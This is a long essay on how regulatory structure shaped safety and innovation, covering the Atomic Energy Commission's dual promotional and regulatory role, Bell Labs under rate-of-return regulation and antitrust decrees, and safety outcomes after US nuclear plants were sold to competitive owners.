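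Beck showed the drafts to an industry committee, which urged the AEC not to publish the detailed results. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter that gave no figures and said only that the consequences could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study. Seaborg had cleared the letter with Holifield. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report on the study. Even Palfrey eventually went along, telling the activist David Pesonen, who had asked for a copy, that no new report was "in existence or contemplated".

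Walker concluded that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development had compromised the integrity of its regulation. He also thought scientists and engineers had lost little, because the study contained no vital new insight into reactor safety. The episode did more harm to accountability, because Congress extended the insurance program for ten years without a public estimate of the damage it might have to cover, while the industry that benefited had seen drafts of the study.

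### Fallout and radiation limits

The AEC's weapons work created a different conflict, because the agency both tested bombs and judged whether the fallout was dangerous. In 1953 Utah ranchers lost thousands of sheep that had grazed downwind of tests in Nevada. AEC officials denied that radiation was responsible, and the ranchers lost a lawsuit in 1956. The judge in that case concluded in 1982 that the government had deceived the court, but an appeals court overturned that ruling.

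By the late 1950s fallout had become a national political issue. Independent committees of radiation experts lowered their recommended limits, and the AEC applied the new limits to its licensees from January 1961. It did not have to follow the same rules itself. The 1954 Act exempted its weapons plants from licensing, and the agency's own policy allowed it to depart from safety standards at its reactors when "overriding national security considerations" required it.

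Two scientists at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, challenged the radiation limits for nuclear power plants in 1969. They calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. The AEC answered that they had extrapolated from much higher doses, and that the whole population could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary. Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC. In 1968, most plants released less than 3 percent of their limit for radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 percent of their limit for gases.

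In June 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed to reduce permitted releases by a factor of about 100. According to Walker and Wellock, it did so partly to reassure the public and weaken the critics. The change shows that pressure from inside an AEC laboratory could produce stricter rules, but it probably prevented little harm, since most plants' releases were already far below the old limits.

### Would the emergency cooling work?

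The most damaging dispute was about what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after a reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe broke and the water escaped, an emergency core cooling system would have to pump in more before the fuel melted. Engineers had long relied on the containment building as a last defense if that system failed. But reactors were quickly getting larger, and in 1967 an AEC task force found that a molten core might break through the containment. Safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested in realistic conditions.

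The AEC had been planning LOFT, a test reactor in Idaho, since the early 1960s. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, controlled the budget for safety research, and the licensing staff who needed the results could not order the work themselves. Shaw's superiors and the Joint Committee wanted a commercial breeder reactor as soon as possible. Yearly spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Walker blamed LOFT's delays on tight budgets, poor management by the contractor Phillips Petroleum, a change in the test program and the strict construction standards that Shaw imposed.

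In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran smaller experiments with an electrically heated model core 9 inches long. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. The tests showed that the AEC's methods for predicting such an accident were unreliable, but they did not prove that real systems would fail, because a commercial reactor's core was 12 feet long and its pipes were arranged differently.

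AEC officials tried to keep the results quiet and at first withheld them even from the Joint Committee. They were under pressure to speed up licensing, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. In June 1971, before an internal task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat reactors could generate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to oppose the misuse of technology, called the rules vague and meaningless. Staff at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of these doubts but expressed them more mildly.

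The AEC held public hearings to settle the matter for all plants at once. They opened in January 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Laboratory researchers testified under cross-examination that they lacked confidence in the calculations behind the rules. One of them, Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge, had studied how overheated fuel rods swell and obstruct the flow of water. Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, also raised safety concerns, and he lost his post in 1973. He later recalled Holifield telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy.

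The final rule, which the AEC announced in December 1973, was somewhat stricter than the interim one. Reactor fuel sits inside metal tubes that react with steam when they get too hot, producing hydrogen and more heat. Companies now had to show by calculation, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that after a pipe break the tubes would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, down from 2,300, and that no more than 17 percent of their thickness would oxidize.

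LOFT finally ran its first nuclear test of such an accident in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than computer models had predicted. The AEC had therefore probably been right that the basic designs were sound for this kind of accident. But it hadn't known that in 1971, and it had acted hastily to protect its licensing program. Walker and Wellock thought this strengthened the charge that the AEC was so determined to promote nuclear power that it didn't pay proper attention to safety.

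### The case for a single agency

In 1956 Anderson asked the Joint Committee's staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against a split at the time, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Most American reactor experts worked for the AEC or its contractors, and the AEC's laboratories could run experiments that no small regulator could afford. The AEC sponsored hundreds of small safety experiments from the early 1950s, and its own researchers discovered the problem with emergency cooling. Industry representatives considered much of this work unnecessary.

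The AEC did not approve every reactor. When Los Angeles wanted to build one at Malibu, the licensing staff saw negligible risk that an earthquake would shift the ground beneath the plant. A licensing board disagreed after 41 days of hearings, and the commissioners upheld the board in 1967. The city abandoned the project three years later. Walker noted that reactor orders were booming when the commissioners ruled, so they had little reason to worry that one refusal would hurt the industry. They had badly needed a success when they decided the Detroit case.

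These points are a good argument for keeping experts close to the technology, but they do not show that the regulator's superiors also had to promote it. The staff who wanted the cooling research could have had their own budget.

### What the 1974 split changed

The AEC had separated its regulatory staff from its other divisions in 1961 and moved that staff to a different site in 1963, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. By 1973 the AEC itself was asking Congress to separate them by law. A split could satisfy both critics of nuclear power, who wanted an independent regulator, and President Nixon, who wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and, after the Arab oil embargo, presumably do it faster.

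President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the AEC closed the following January. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development, the national laboratories and the weapons program. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) puts the development agency's budget at about $4.2 billion, thirty times the NRC's $140 million. But the Act gave the NRC its own research office, so its safety studies no longer competed with the breeder reactor for money within one division.

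The NRC also made the final decisions on safety and had no duty to promote the industry. On its blog, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) credited the separation with making oversight credible. The agency has an obvious interest in that judgment, but the legal change did mean that commissioners could no longer cite a reactor development program of their own as a reason to issue a permit.

Separation did not quickly correct the technical assumptions that the NRC's staff had brought from the AEC. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention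 to small failures and human error. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on.

The Act also left most weapons plants outside the NRC's authority. The development agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, continued to supervise the safety of its own weapons work. Eric Boyle, the department's chief historian, said that over two-thirds of its budget in recent years had gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons development, which includes maintaining the stockpile and cleaning up contaminated sites (Department of Energy, 2025). *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official history of the split, covers the difficulties both agencies had in carrying out the law and ends in the early 1980s, when the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them.

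### Did the regulator become too cautious?

A regulator with no duty to promote an industry gets the blame for an accident but little credit for a plant that opens on time. Critics of the NRC argue that this has led it to guard against very small risks without regard for the cost. President Trump adopted the argument in May 2025 in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. In support, the order pointed out that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

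Complaints about slow licensing are older than the NRC. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970, when one utility executive compared the AEC's process to the Spanish Inquisition. In that time, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload had grown by about 600 percent and its regulatory staff by only about 50 percent. The NRC also gave more than 40 reactors full-power operating licenses in the nine years after August 1980, most of them plants with construction permits from the mid-1970s. But utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. Stricter rules after Three Mile Island added to those costs, but the record doesn't show how much of the decline in orders came from regulation, let alone from separating the regulator from the promoter.

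Congress had already acted on some of these complaints in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The Act also provided new tools for strengthening the agency's workforce, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Governing Legislation*. Trump's order went further by setting an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, directing the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, and requiring it to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The last requirement brings back part of the promotional thinking that Congress removed in 1974, although the NRC still does not develop or own reactors.

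The order gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. When federal funding lapsed in October 2025 and the agency stopped normal operations, a notice on its website listed work under the order among the few activities that would continue.

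## Bell Labs inside a regulated monopoly

Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the technology it regulated, AT&T had private shareholders and outside regulators. It ran nearly all of the American telephone network for most of the twentieth century. State commissions controlled the price of local calls, and from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversaw calls between states.

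AT&T and its subsidiaries were known as the Bell System. Regional operating companies, such as New York Telephone, connected customers. Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, did the research. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), in 1956 the system owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones, and Western Electric made more than 90 percent of all telecommunications equipment.

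The Bell System's revenue was $5.3 billion in 1955, when Bell Labs employed 10,000 people. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) puts the system's whole workforce at around 750,000. Watzinger and colleagues also give lower totals for 1956 (598,000 employees and $2.9 billion in revenue), but these probably describe an earlier year, since their own figures put revenue at $3.2 billion in 1950.

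### From the telephone bill to the laboratory

Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs through their monthly bills, which covered both the operating companies' fees to AT&T and the prices they paid Western Electric for equipment. Under agreements with AT&T, the operating companies paid it a percentage of their revenue. In return, they could use its patents and Bell Labs' research, as Judge Mercure noted in a later court case. AT&T spent part of the fees on research and on systems engineering, which involved planning how the parts of the network would fit together. Western Electric paid to develop the products it would manufacture, according to the encyclopedia article *Bell Labs*, and could recover the cost in its prices to the operating companies.

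When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would be useful for telephones. Harold Arnold, its first head of research, wanted to cover everything from metallurgy and magnetism to physiology and psychology. A small company would have struggled to use such varied results, but AT&T's managers assumed that some part of the enormous Bell System would eventually find a use for them. By 1950 Bell Labs employed about 1 percent of all American scientists and engineers. Its researchers had invented the transistor and founded information theory and radio astronomy.

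### How rate-of-return regulation works

Bell's regulators used rate-of-return regulation, a form of price control that lets a firm recover its costs plus a set percentage on its invested capital. The formula is:

Allowed revenue = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the company's plant and equipment, minus the depreciation customers have already paid for. An imaginary telephone company might have one million customers, a rate base of $100 million, and yearly costs of $40 million for operating expenses, $5 million for depreciation and $5 million for taxes. If the regulator allows an 8 percent return on the rate base, the company can earn $8 million for its investors, so it may collect $58 million a year, or $58 from each customer.

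Now suppose the company spends another $1 million a year on research, and the regulator accepts this as a legitimate expense. Each customer pays a dollar more, and the investors still get their $8 million. A competitive company would have to take the million out of its profits and hope for a useful result before its rivals copied the idea. The regulated company can wait much longer because its customers cover the cost and can't switch to another company.

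Watzinger and colleagues thought this explained why Bell had little reason to cut research even after it lost control of its patents in 1956. AT&T's reported research spending stayed at about 0.5 percent of its operating revenue from 1949 to 1960, and Bell Labs grew to 15,000 people by 1965. Across the whole Bell System, research spending was 2 to 3 percent of revenue between 1966 and 1982. The formula explains how Bell could afford long-term research, but it doesn't explain why the research was so good, since investors earned the same $8 million whether or not the scientists discovered anything.

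In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that the same formula can reward a company for using too much capital. Suppose investors would accept a 6 percent return, but the regulator allows 8. The company must choose between buying a $10 million machine and spending an extra $1 million a year on repairs to an old one. In its first year the machine costs $1.1 million, made up of $600,000 in financing and $500,000 in depreciation. Repairs cost less but add nothing to the allowed profit. The machine adds $800,000, which is $200,000 more than the investors needed. The company therefore has a reason to buy it, and customers pay $1.3 million instead of $1 million.

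In the general version of the Averch–Johnson effect, a company chooses its equipment as if the cost of capital were r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ), where r is the true cost of capital and s is the allowed return. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the extra profit the company could make if the regulator let it keep one more dollar. Whenever s is higher than r, capital looks cheaper to the company than it really is. The effect disappears if the regulator sets s equal to r. It also weakens when prices stay fixed for several years between reviews, because the company keeps any savings it makes in the meantime. Economists who looked for the effect in real companies, mostly electric utilities, got conflicting results.

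The Averch–Johnson effect rewarded putting expensive, long-lived equipment into the network, including equipment that Bell Labs designed. It did not reward research directly, because scientists' salaries were an operating expense. Averch and Johnson also noticed a danger to competitors. A regulated company could enter another market and sell there at a loss, provided the regulator counted the new equipment in the company's rate base and let it recover the loss from other customers.

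### The 1956 consent decree

The Justice Department sued AT&T in January 1949, seeking to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing manufacturers. According to the complaint, Bell had closed the equipment market to everyone else by having its operating companies buy from Western Electric under exclusive contracts and by refusing to license its patents to competitors.

The Defense Department sided with Bell. Bell Labs had helped develop the Allies' radar in the Second World War, and the Bell System ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1952 Bell won a freeze of the lawsuit on the grounds that the country needed the company for the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office the following year, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. Charles Wilson,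 the Secretary of Defense, wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from the rest of Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

The two sides settled on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order whose terms they had negotiated. It left the Bell System intact but required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge to anyone who applied, except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had agreements to exchange patents with it. This requirement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents. Bell also had to license its later patents, but could charge reasonable royalties for them. The decree barred Bell from any business other than telecommunications, which kept it out of the new computer industry.

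Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, had warned in 1954 that licensing at reasonable rates would be "only good window dressing", because Western Electric's position was already too strong for competitors to catch up. A House subcommittee investigated the settlement and exposed the lobbying behind it. In 1959 it called the decree "devoid of merit", but its report had no effect on the decree.

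### Who used the free patents

The decree makes an unusually good test of whether a monopolist's patents hold back other inventors, because it changed access to the patents without changing the industry's structure. Watzinger and colleagues measured follow-on innovation by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's old ones, since inventors who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other companies that came from the same year and technical field and had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit.

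Citations to the two groups followed the same path until 1954. The Bell patents then received more citations than the other group until around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Other companies cited each Bell patent an average of 0.135 times a year, 17 percent more than the estimated 0.115 without the decree. That amounts to close to 1,000 extra citations across all 7,820 patents. Watzinger and colleagues looked separately at General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which could already use Bell's patents. These companies did not cite Bell more often after the decree, so a general surge of interest in Bell's technologies is an unlikely explanation.

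Start-ups and individual inventors gained the most from the decree, citing Bell's patents 32 percent more often than they would have without it. The increase among larger and older firms was about 6 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Before 1956 Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sale price, with lower rates for companies that could offer patents of their own in exchange, which left inventors without patents little to bargain with.

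Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. A competitor could now copy Bell's designs, but Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market.

The main result held up in later work. The abstract of the journal version by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also titled *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, reports a lasting increase in innovation, again only outside telecommunications, but gives no percentages. According to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the published graphs show the gap opening in 1956, a year later than in the working paper. Nagler and colleagues repeated the 2020 design without the transistor patents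 and found an increase of 0.18 citations on an average of 1.09, again about 17 percent. The figures of 32 and 6 percent are less certain because they come from the 2017 working paper.

The transistor spread much faster, even before the decree. In a nine-day course in April 1952, Bell taught more than 100 people from almost 40 companies how transistors worked and how to make them. Over 30 companies then bought licenses, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. The antitrust case was one motive, since managers did not want to draw attention to Bell's power by charging high prices. Some Bell engineers also expected the company to benefit from other companies' improvements. Sony, then a young company, took a license in 1953 and built a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors at the course.

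Using a similar matching method, Nagler and colleagues found that citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent after 1952. Citations did not rise further when the decree cut the royalties to zero, so access to the technology seems to have mattered more than its price. Companies that attended the course responded most strongly relative to their size, although most of the extra patents came from companies that had not attended. The estimate is less certain than the one for the decree because it is based on only 72 patents, and almost nothing else from the period was comparable to the transistor. Nagler and colleagues also could not tell whether licensing produced more inventions or the same ones sooner.

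Other cases suggest that compulsory licensing helps competitors when patents are the main thing keeping them out. Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* describes how the United States confiscated German-owned patents during the First World War and licensed some of them to American firms. Patenting by American inventors rose by an additional 20 percent in the affected fields. *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023) examines a 1975 order that made Xerox license its photocopier patents. Other companies' patenting in the relevant technologies rose by about 1.4 percent, almost entirely because of Japanese firms that already made copiers. The increase was small, but it came in Xerox's own industry. Xerox had used its patents to exclude rivals, whereas Bell could exclude them because it owned the companies that bought the equipment.

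### What Bell kept off the market

Bell Labs also produced inventions that AT&T did not want to sell. In 1934 an engineer there, Clarence Hickman, built an answering machine that recorded messages magnetically. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) recounts that managers kept it secret because they thought people would make fewer calls if they feared being recorded. A competitive company might have had the same worry, but it would also have had to worry about a rival selling the machine first.

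It is harder to say how often this happened. An FCC investigation in the 1930s found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of the inventions they covered. Many of the unused inventions probably had no use in telephones, since Bell's scientists researched so many subjects. In *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T*, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023) add that customers waited about seventy years for a telephone in any color but black, and that Finns could buy cell phones two years before Americans, although Bell had developed much of the technology. The FCC shared the blame for the cell phone delay, because it took more than a decade to decide which radio frequencies the phones could use and who could offer the service.

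AT&T also kept other companies' inventions off its network. Its rules barred customers from attaching anything the telephone company had not supplied. The best-known example was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so people nearby couldn't overhear the conversation. It had no electrical parts, but AT&T argued that such attachments could harm telephone service, and in 1955 the FCC agreed. A federal appeals court overturned that ruling the following year, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that helped them and did not harm the public.

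AT&T read the judgment narrowly and continued to ban devices that connected to the network. One of them was the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio so that someone at a remote site, such as an oil field, could talk to a person on an ordinary telephone. In 1968 the FCC found that the Carterfone did no harm and struck down the ban. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from Bell before connecting other companies' equipment. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards, and any manufacturer could register and sell a product that met them.

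### Reliability and safety investment

A telephone network can't cause a disaster like a reactor accident, but people depend on it to call an ambulance or the police, so spending on reliability is the nearest equivalent to safety investment. In *The Role of Quality Assurance in the Bell System* (1956), R. B. Murphy, an engineer at Bell Labs, described one part of this spending. The laboratory's quality assurance department represented the operating companies by setting inspection requirements for Western Electric's products, investigating complaints and surveying the quality of individual items. The inspectors knew the equipment well, but they worked for a laboratory that AT&T and Western Electric owned.

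Bell set very high standards for reliability. Its engineers designed the first large electronic switch, which began service in 1965, to be out of action for no more than two hours in 40 years. The operating companies rented telephones to customers and kept title to them, as the US Department of Justice noted in its papers for a later lawsuit. Bell therefore had to pay when a telephone broke, which gave it a good reason to build equipment that lasted.

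The pricing formula also encouraged reliability, since a spare switch went into the rate base and earned a return. This makes Bell's spending difficult to judge, because the same switch could be a sensible precaution or an example of the Averch–Johnson effect, and customers had no cheaper, less reliable company to compare Bell with. Despite Bell's high standards, New York Telephone underestimated demand in the late 1960s, and in 1969 many customers in New York City had trouble getting a dial tone.

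The dispute over attachments raised the separate question of whether the network's safety depended on Bell owning everything connected to it. A badly designed device could send a dangerous voltage down the line, but the FCC's registration program dealt with that risk by testing devices against a published standard, and the network went on working. AT&T had a real engineering concern and a commercial interest in exaggerating it, and for decades the regulator relied mainly on AT&T's own engineers to separate the real risk from the exaggeration.

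### Could regulators check the costs?

Rate-of-return regulation works only if the regulator knows what the company's costs should be. Western Electric made those costs very hard to judge. It sold to its sister companies and had more than 90 percent of the market, so there were few outside prices for comparison. If it charged too much for a switch, it made an extra profit on the sale, and the operating company earned a return on the inflated price. State commissions regulated the operating company but had no direct control over Western Electric. In 1930 the Supreme Court told a lower court in an Illinois rate case to determine Western Electric's profits and what AT&T's services to the local company cost.

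Customers used the same telephone and wire for local and long-distance calls, so any division of the cost between the two services was partly arbitrary. AT&T could assign more of the shared cost to services where it had no competition and less to services where it did.

For three decades the FCC relied mostly on informal negotiations with AT&T, and it did not open a full investigation of the company's rates until 1965. In December 1971 it announced that it lacked the resources to complete an inquiry into AT&T's costs and Western Electric's prices, then changed its mind after public protests. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T later testified that the agency had never been able to enforce the law against the company effectively.

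Regulators could block a price increase, and they made Bell justify its requests in public, but they were much less successful at finding out whether the underlying costs were reasonable. The most serious challenges to Bell came from the courts, after competitors complained and the Justice Department sued.

### The 1984 breakup

In November 1974 the Justice Department filed a second lawsuit, which made much the same accusations about equipment as the 1949 suit and also accused Bell of refusing to connect rival long-distance companies to its local networks. The Defense Department again opposed a breakup, but this time William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, resisted pressure to settle from both it and the rest of the Reagan administration. Baxter believed that regulation itself gave Bell a motive to monopolize, because tight limits on its earnings from local service made it more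 attractive to use the local network to win profits in other markets.

AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its operating companies, and seven independent regional companies took them over on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their customers and could not manufacture equipment. They soon began buying from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of the operating companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

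Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in closely related ones where it had not. The two had moved together since 1970, but after the breakup American inventors filed 19 percent more patents in Bell's technologies (margin of error 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra a year. Companies that already held patents accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase, which suggests that many capable firms had been waiting for a chance to sell. The new patents also covered a wider range of technical approaches and cited Bell's work less often.

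More patents do not always mean more innovation, because companies may patent more when they face more competitors. But other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending, from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent. The United States had changed its rules for data services in 1980 and begun to allow software patents in 1981, which could also have increased patenting. Excluding software and data patents, the increase in patents was still 16 percent. Watzinger and Schnitzer concluded that the country had been missing out on inventions before the breakup, despite decades of regulation and the free licensing of 1956.

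Many people feared the breakup would ruin Bell Labs. The laboratory had more than 25,000 employees in 1982, and about 7,000 of them were due to move to other parts of the old system, according to *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*. To estimate what would have happened without a breakup, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric into an artificial company whose patenting had closely followed Bell's until 1981. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this artificial company, a drop of 24 percent. The number of their most influential patents, those in the top tenth of their field by later citations, did not fall and may have risen.

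AT&T's research budget grew from about $2 billion a year at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, and about a tenth of Bell Labs' share still went to basic research. Work done there between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes. Ian Ross, the president of Bell Labs, estimated that ideas were becoming products about 30 percent faster.

These results are good evidence that Bell's monopoly had held back telecommunications, but they cover only the first years after the breakup, when scientists hired under the old system were still at work. Patent counts also can't show whether the laboratory had become less likely to produce another transistor. In 1996 AT&T moved most of Bell Labs into a new equipment company, Lucent, whose sales collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended a few years later. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and within two years the combined company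 was withdrawing from basic physics research. Bell Labs might have kept that research if local telephone customers had still been paying for it. But the crash also ruined many equipment makers that had never belonged to a monopoly, so the breakup is only one possible cause of the withdrawal.

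## Ownership and safety at nuclear plants and public utilities

Like the Bell System, many US electric utilities were regulated monopolies that later faced competition. In the late 1990s many states began to deregulate their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies (Davis and Wolfram, 2011, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). Regulators had set the utilities' prices based on their costs, while the new owners sold power in competitive wholesale markets. The reactors and their safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), stayed the same.

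These sales help to answer the narrow question of whether the type of owner affects safety when the technology and the safety regulator stay the same. American pollution and drinking water laws provide another comparison, because they apply the same rules to power plants, hospitals and waterworks run by governments and by private companies. All of this evidence is about running facilities, where staff repeat a known process and inspectors can check it against written standards, rather than about research, where the hazards may still be unknown.

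### A model of cost-cutting and quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models when a private owner can be expected to sacrifice too much quality to cut costs. In the model, a government wants a service, such as a prison, and can either run it with public employees or hire a private company. The manager can put effort into cutting costs, which may lower quality, or into improving quality. The contract can't cover everything that matters, so it neither forbids the cuts nor requires the improvements. Hart and colleagues noted that the contract can also stand for the regulation of a private firm, so the model fits a nuclear plant whose license leaves some safety practices to the owner's judgment.

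A private owner can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's permission for both kinds of change, so the two bargain over what a cost cut is worth after subtracting the harm to quality. The public manager also has less bargaining power, because the government could hire someone else and still use part of the idea.

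In the model, e is the effort spent on cutting costs and i the effort spent on quality. The cuts save c(e) but reduce quality by b(e), and the improvements are worth β(i). The government would lose a share λ of the gains if it replaced the public manager. Each manager keeps working until one more dollar of effort brings in exactly one more dollar of personal benefit. A prime marks the gain or harm from that last dollar of effort:

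- Best for society: c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1
- Private owner: c′(e) = 1 and β′(i)/2 = 1
- Public manager: (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

The private owner's conditions omit the harm b, so the owner cuts costs too much. The public manager does too little of everything because λ/2 is at most one half.

Suppose that spending e on cost-cutting saves 8√e, that spending i on quality produces improvements worth 8√i, and that λ is one half, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The private owner then spends $16 million on cutting costs and $4 million on quality, however much harm the cuts do. The table compares a service where each dollar saved does 25 cents of harm with one where it does 75 cents.

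| Harm per dollar saved | Owner | Savings | Harm | Improvements | Effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | Private | 32 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 cents | Public | 6 | 1.5 | 8 | 1.6 | 10.9 |
| 75 cents | Private | 32 | 24 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 75 cents | Public | 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 1.1 | 7.4 |

With these numbers, private ownership produces the better result only if each dollar saved does less than about 63 cents of harm. Hart and colleagues assumed that the harm never exceeds the saving, although they said the other case was easy to analyze. That other case is more worrying for a reactor, where skipping a cheap inspection could contribute to a very expensive accident. If each dollar saved did $1.50 of harm, private ownership would produce a net loss of 20, while the public manager would make no cuts and produce a gain of 7.

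Competition can remove the private owner's bias if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. That doesn't work for reactor safety, because electricity from a dangerous plant is identical to electricity from a safe one. Hart and colleagues also considered officials who don't serve the public. A politician who takes bribes may privatize too much, because a private owner can pay a larger bribe for the contract than a manager with no job security would pay for the post. A politician who wants to reward a public sector union may instead keep too many services public.

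The reactor sales don't match the model exactly, because most of the sellers were also private companies. But rate-of-return regulation had given the utilities' managers weak incentives, like those of the model's public manager, while the new owners kept the gains from running a plant better. The model therefore predicts that the new owners would try harder both to cut costs and to run the plants well, but it doesn't predict which effect would matter more for safety.

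### Safety after the reactor sales

Davis and Wolfram found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it raised the reactors' operating efficiency by 10 percent, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year. Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would achieve these gains by neglecting safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences. She compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept. For example, if malfunctions fell from 10 a year to 6 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 7 at the others, the method would attribute a drop of 3 to the national trend and the remaining drop of 1 to the sales. She also controlled for differences in technology and size. The method works only if both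 groups would have followed the same trend without the sales, which nobody can observe. This assumption is more plausible because the sales depended heavily on which states had deregulated, and when.

Hausman's four main measures of safety were "initiating events" (unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to those that were not sold, even though the sold reactors ran for more hours and so had more opportunities for something to go wrong. Hausman concluded that safety had not worsened and had probably improved.

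She called the estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are rare. If 50 reactors each averaged one event every two years, they would have about 25 events a year, and chance alone would often raise or lower that total by 5, or 20 percent. A real improvement of 10 or 15 percent would be hard to tell from luck without many years of data. Some of the measures are also indirect. Enforcement actions depend partly on how strict the inspectors are. Workers receive much of their radiation during refueling and repairs, so shorter outages could reduce their exposure without making an accident less likely.

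Hausman's explanation was that an unsafe plant loses money when it has to shut down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $60 per megawatt-hour earns $1.44 million a day, so a month-long shutdown costs about $43 million in revenue, before any repairs. The shutdown saves little, because running costs are low and most of them continue. A competitive owner bears that loss, whereas a price-regulated utility could often recover the cost of replacement power from its customers. In Hausman's view, this led the new owners to improve management and maintenance, which raised both output and safety.

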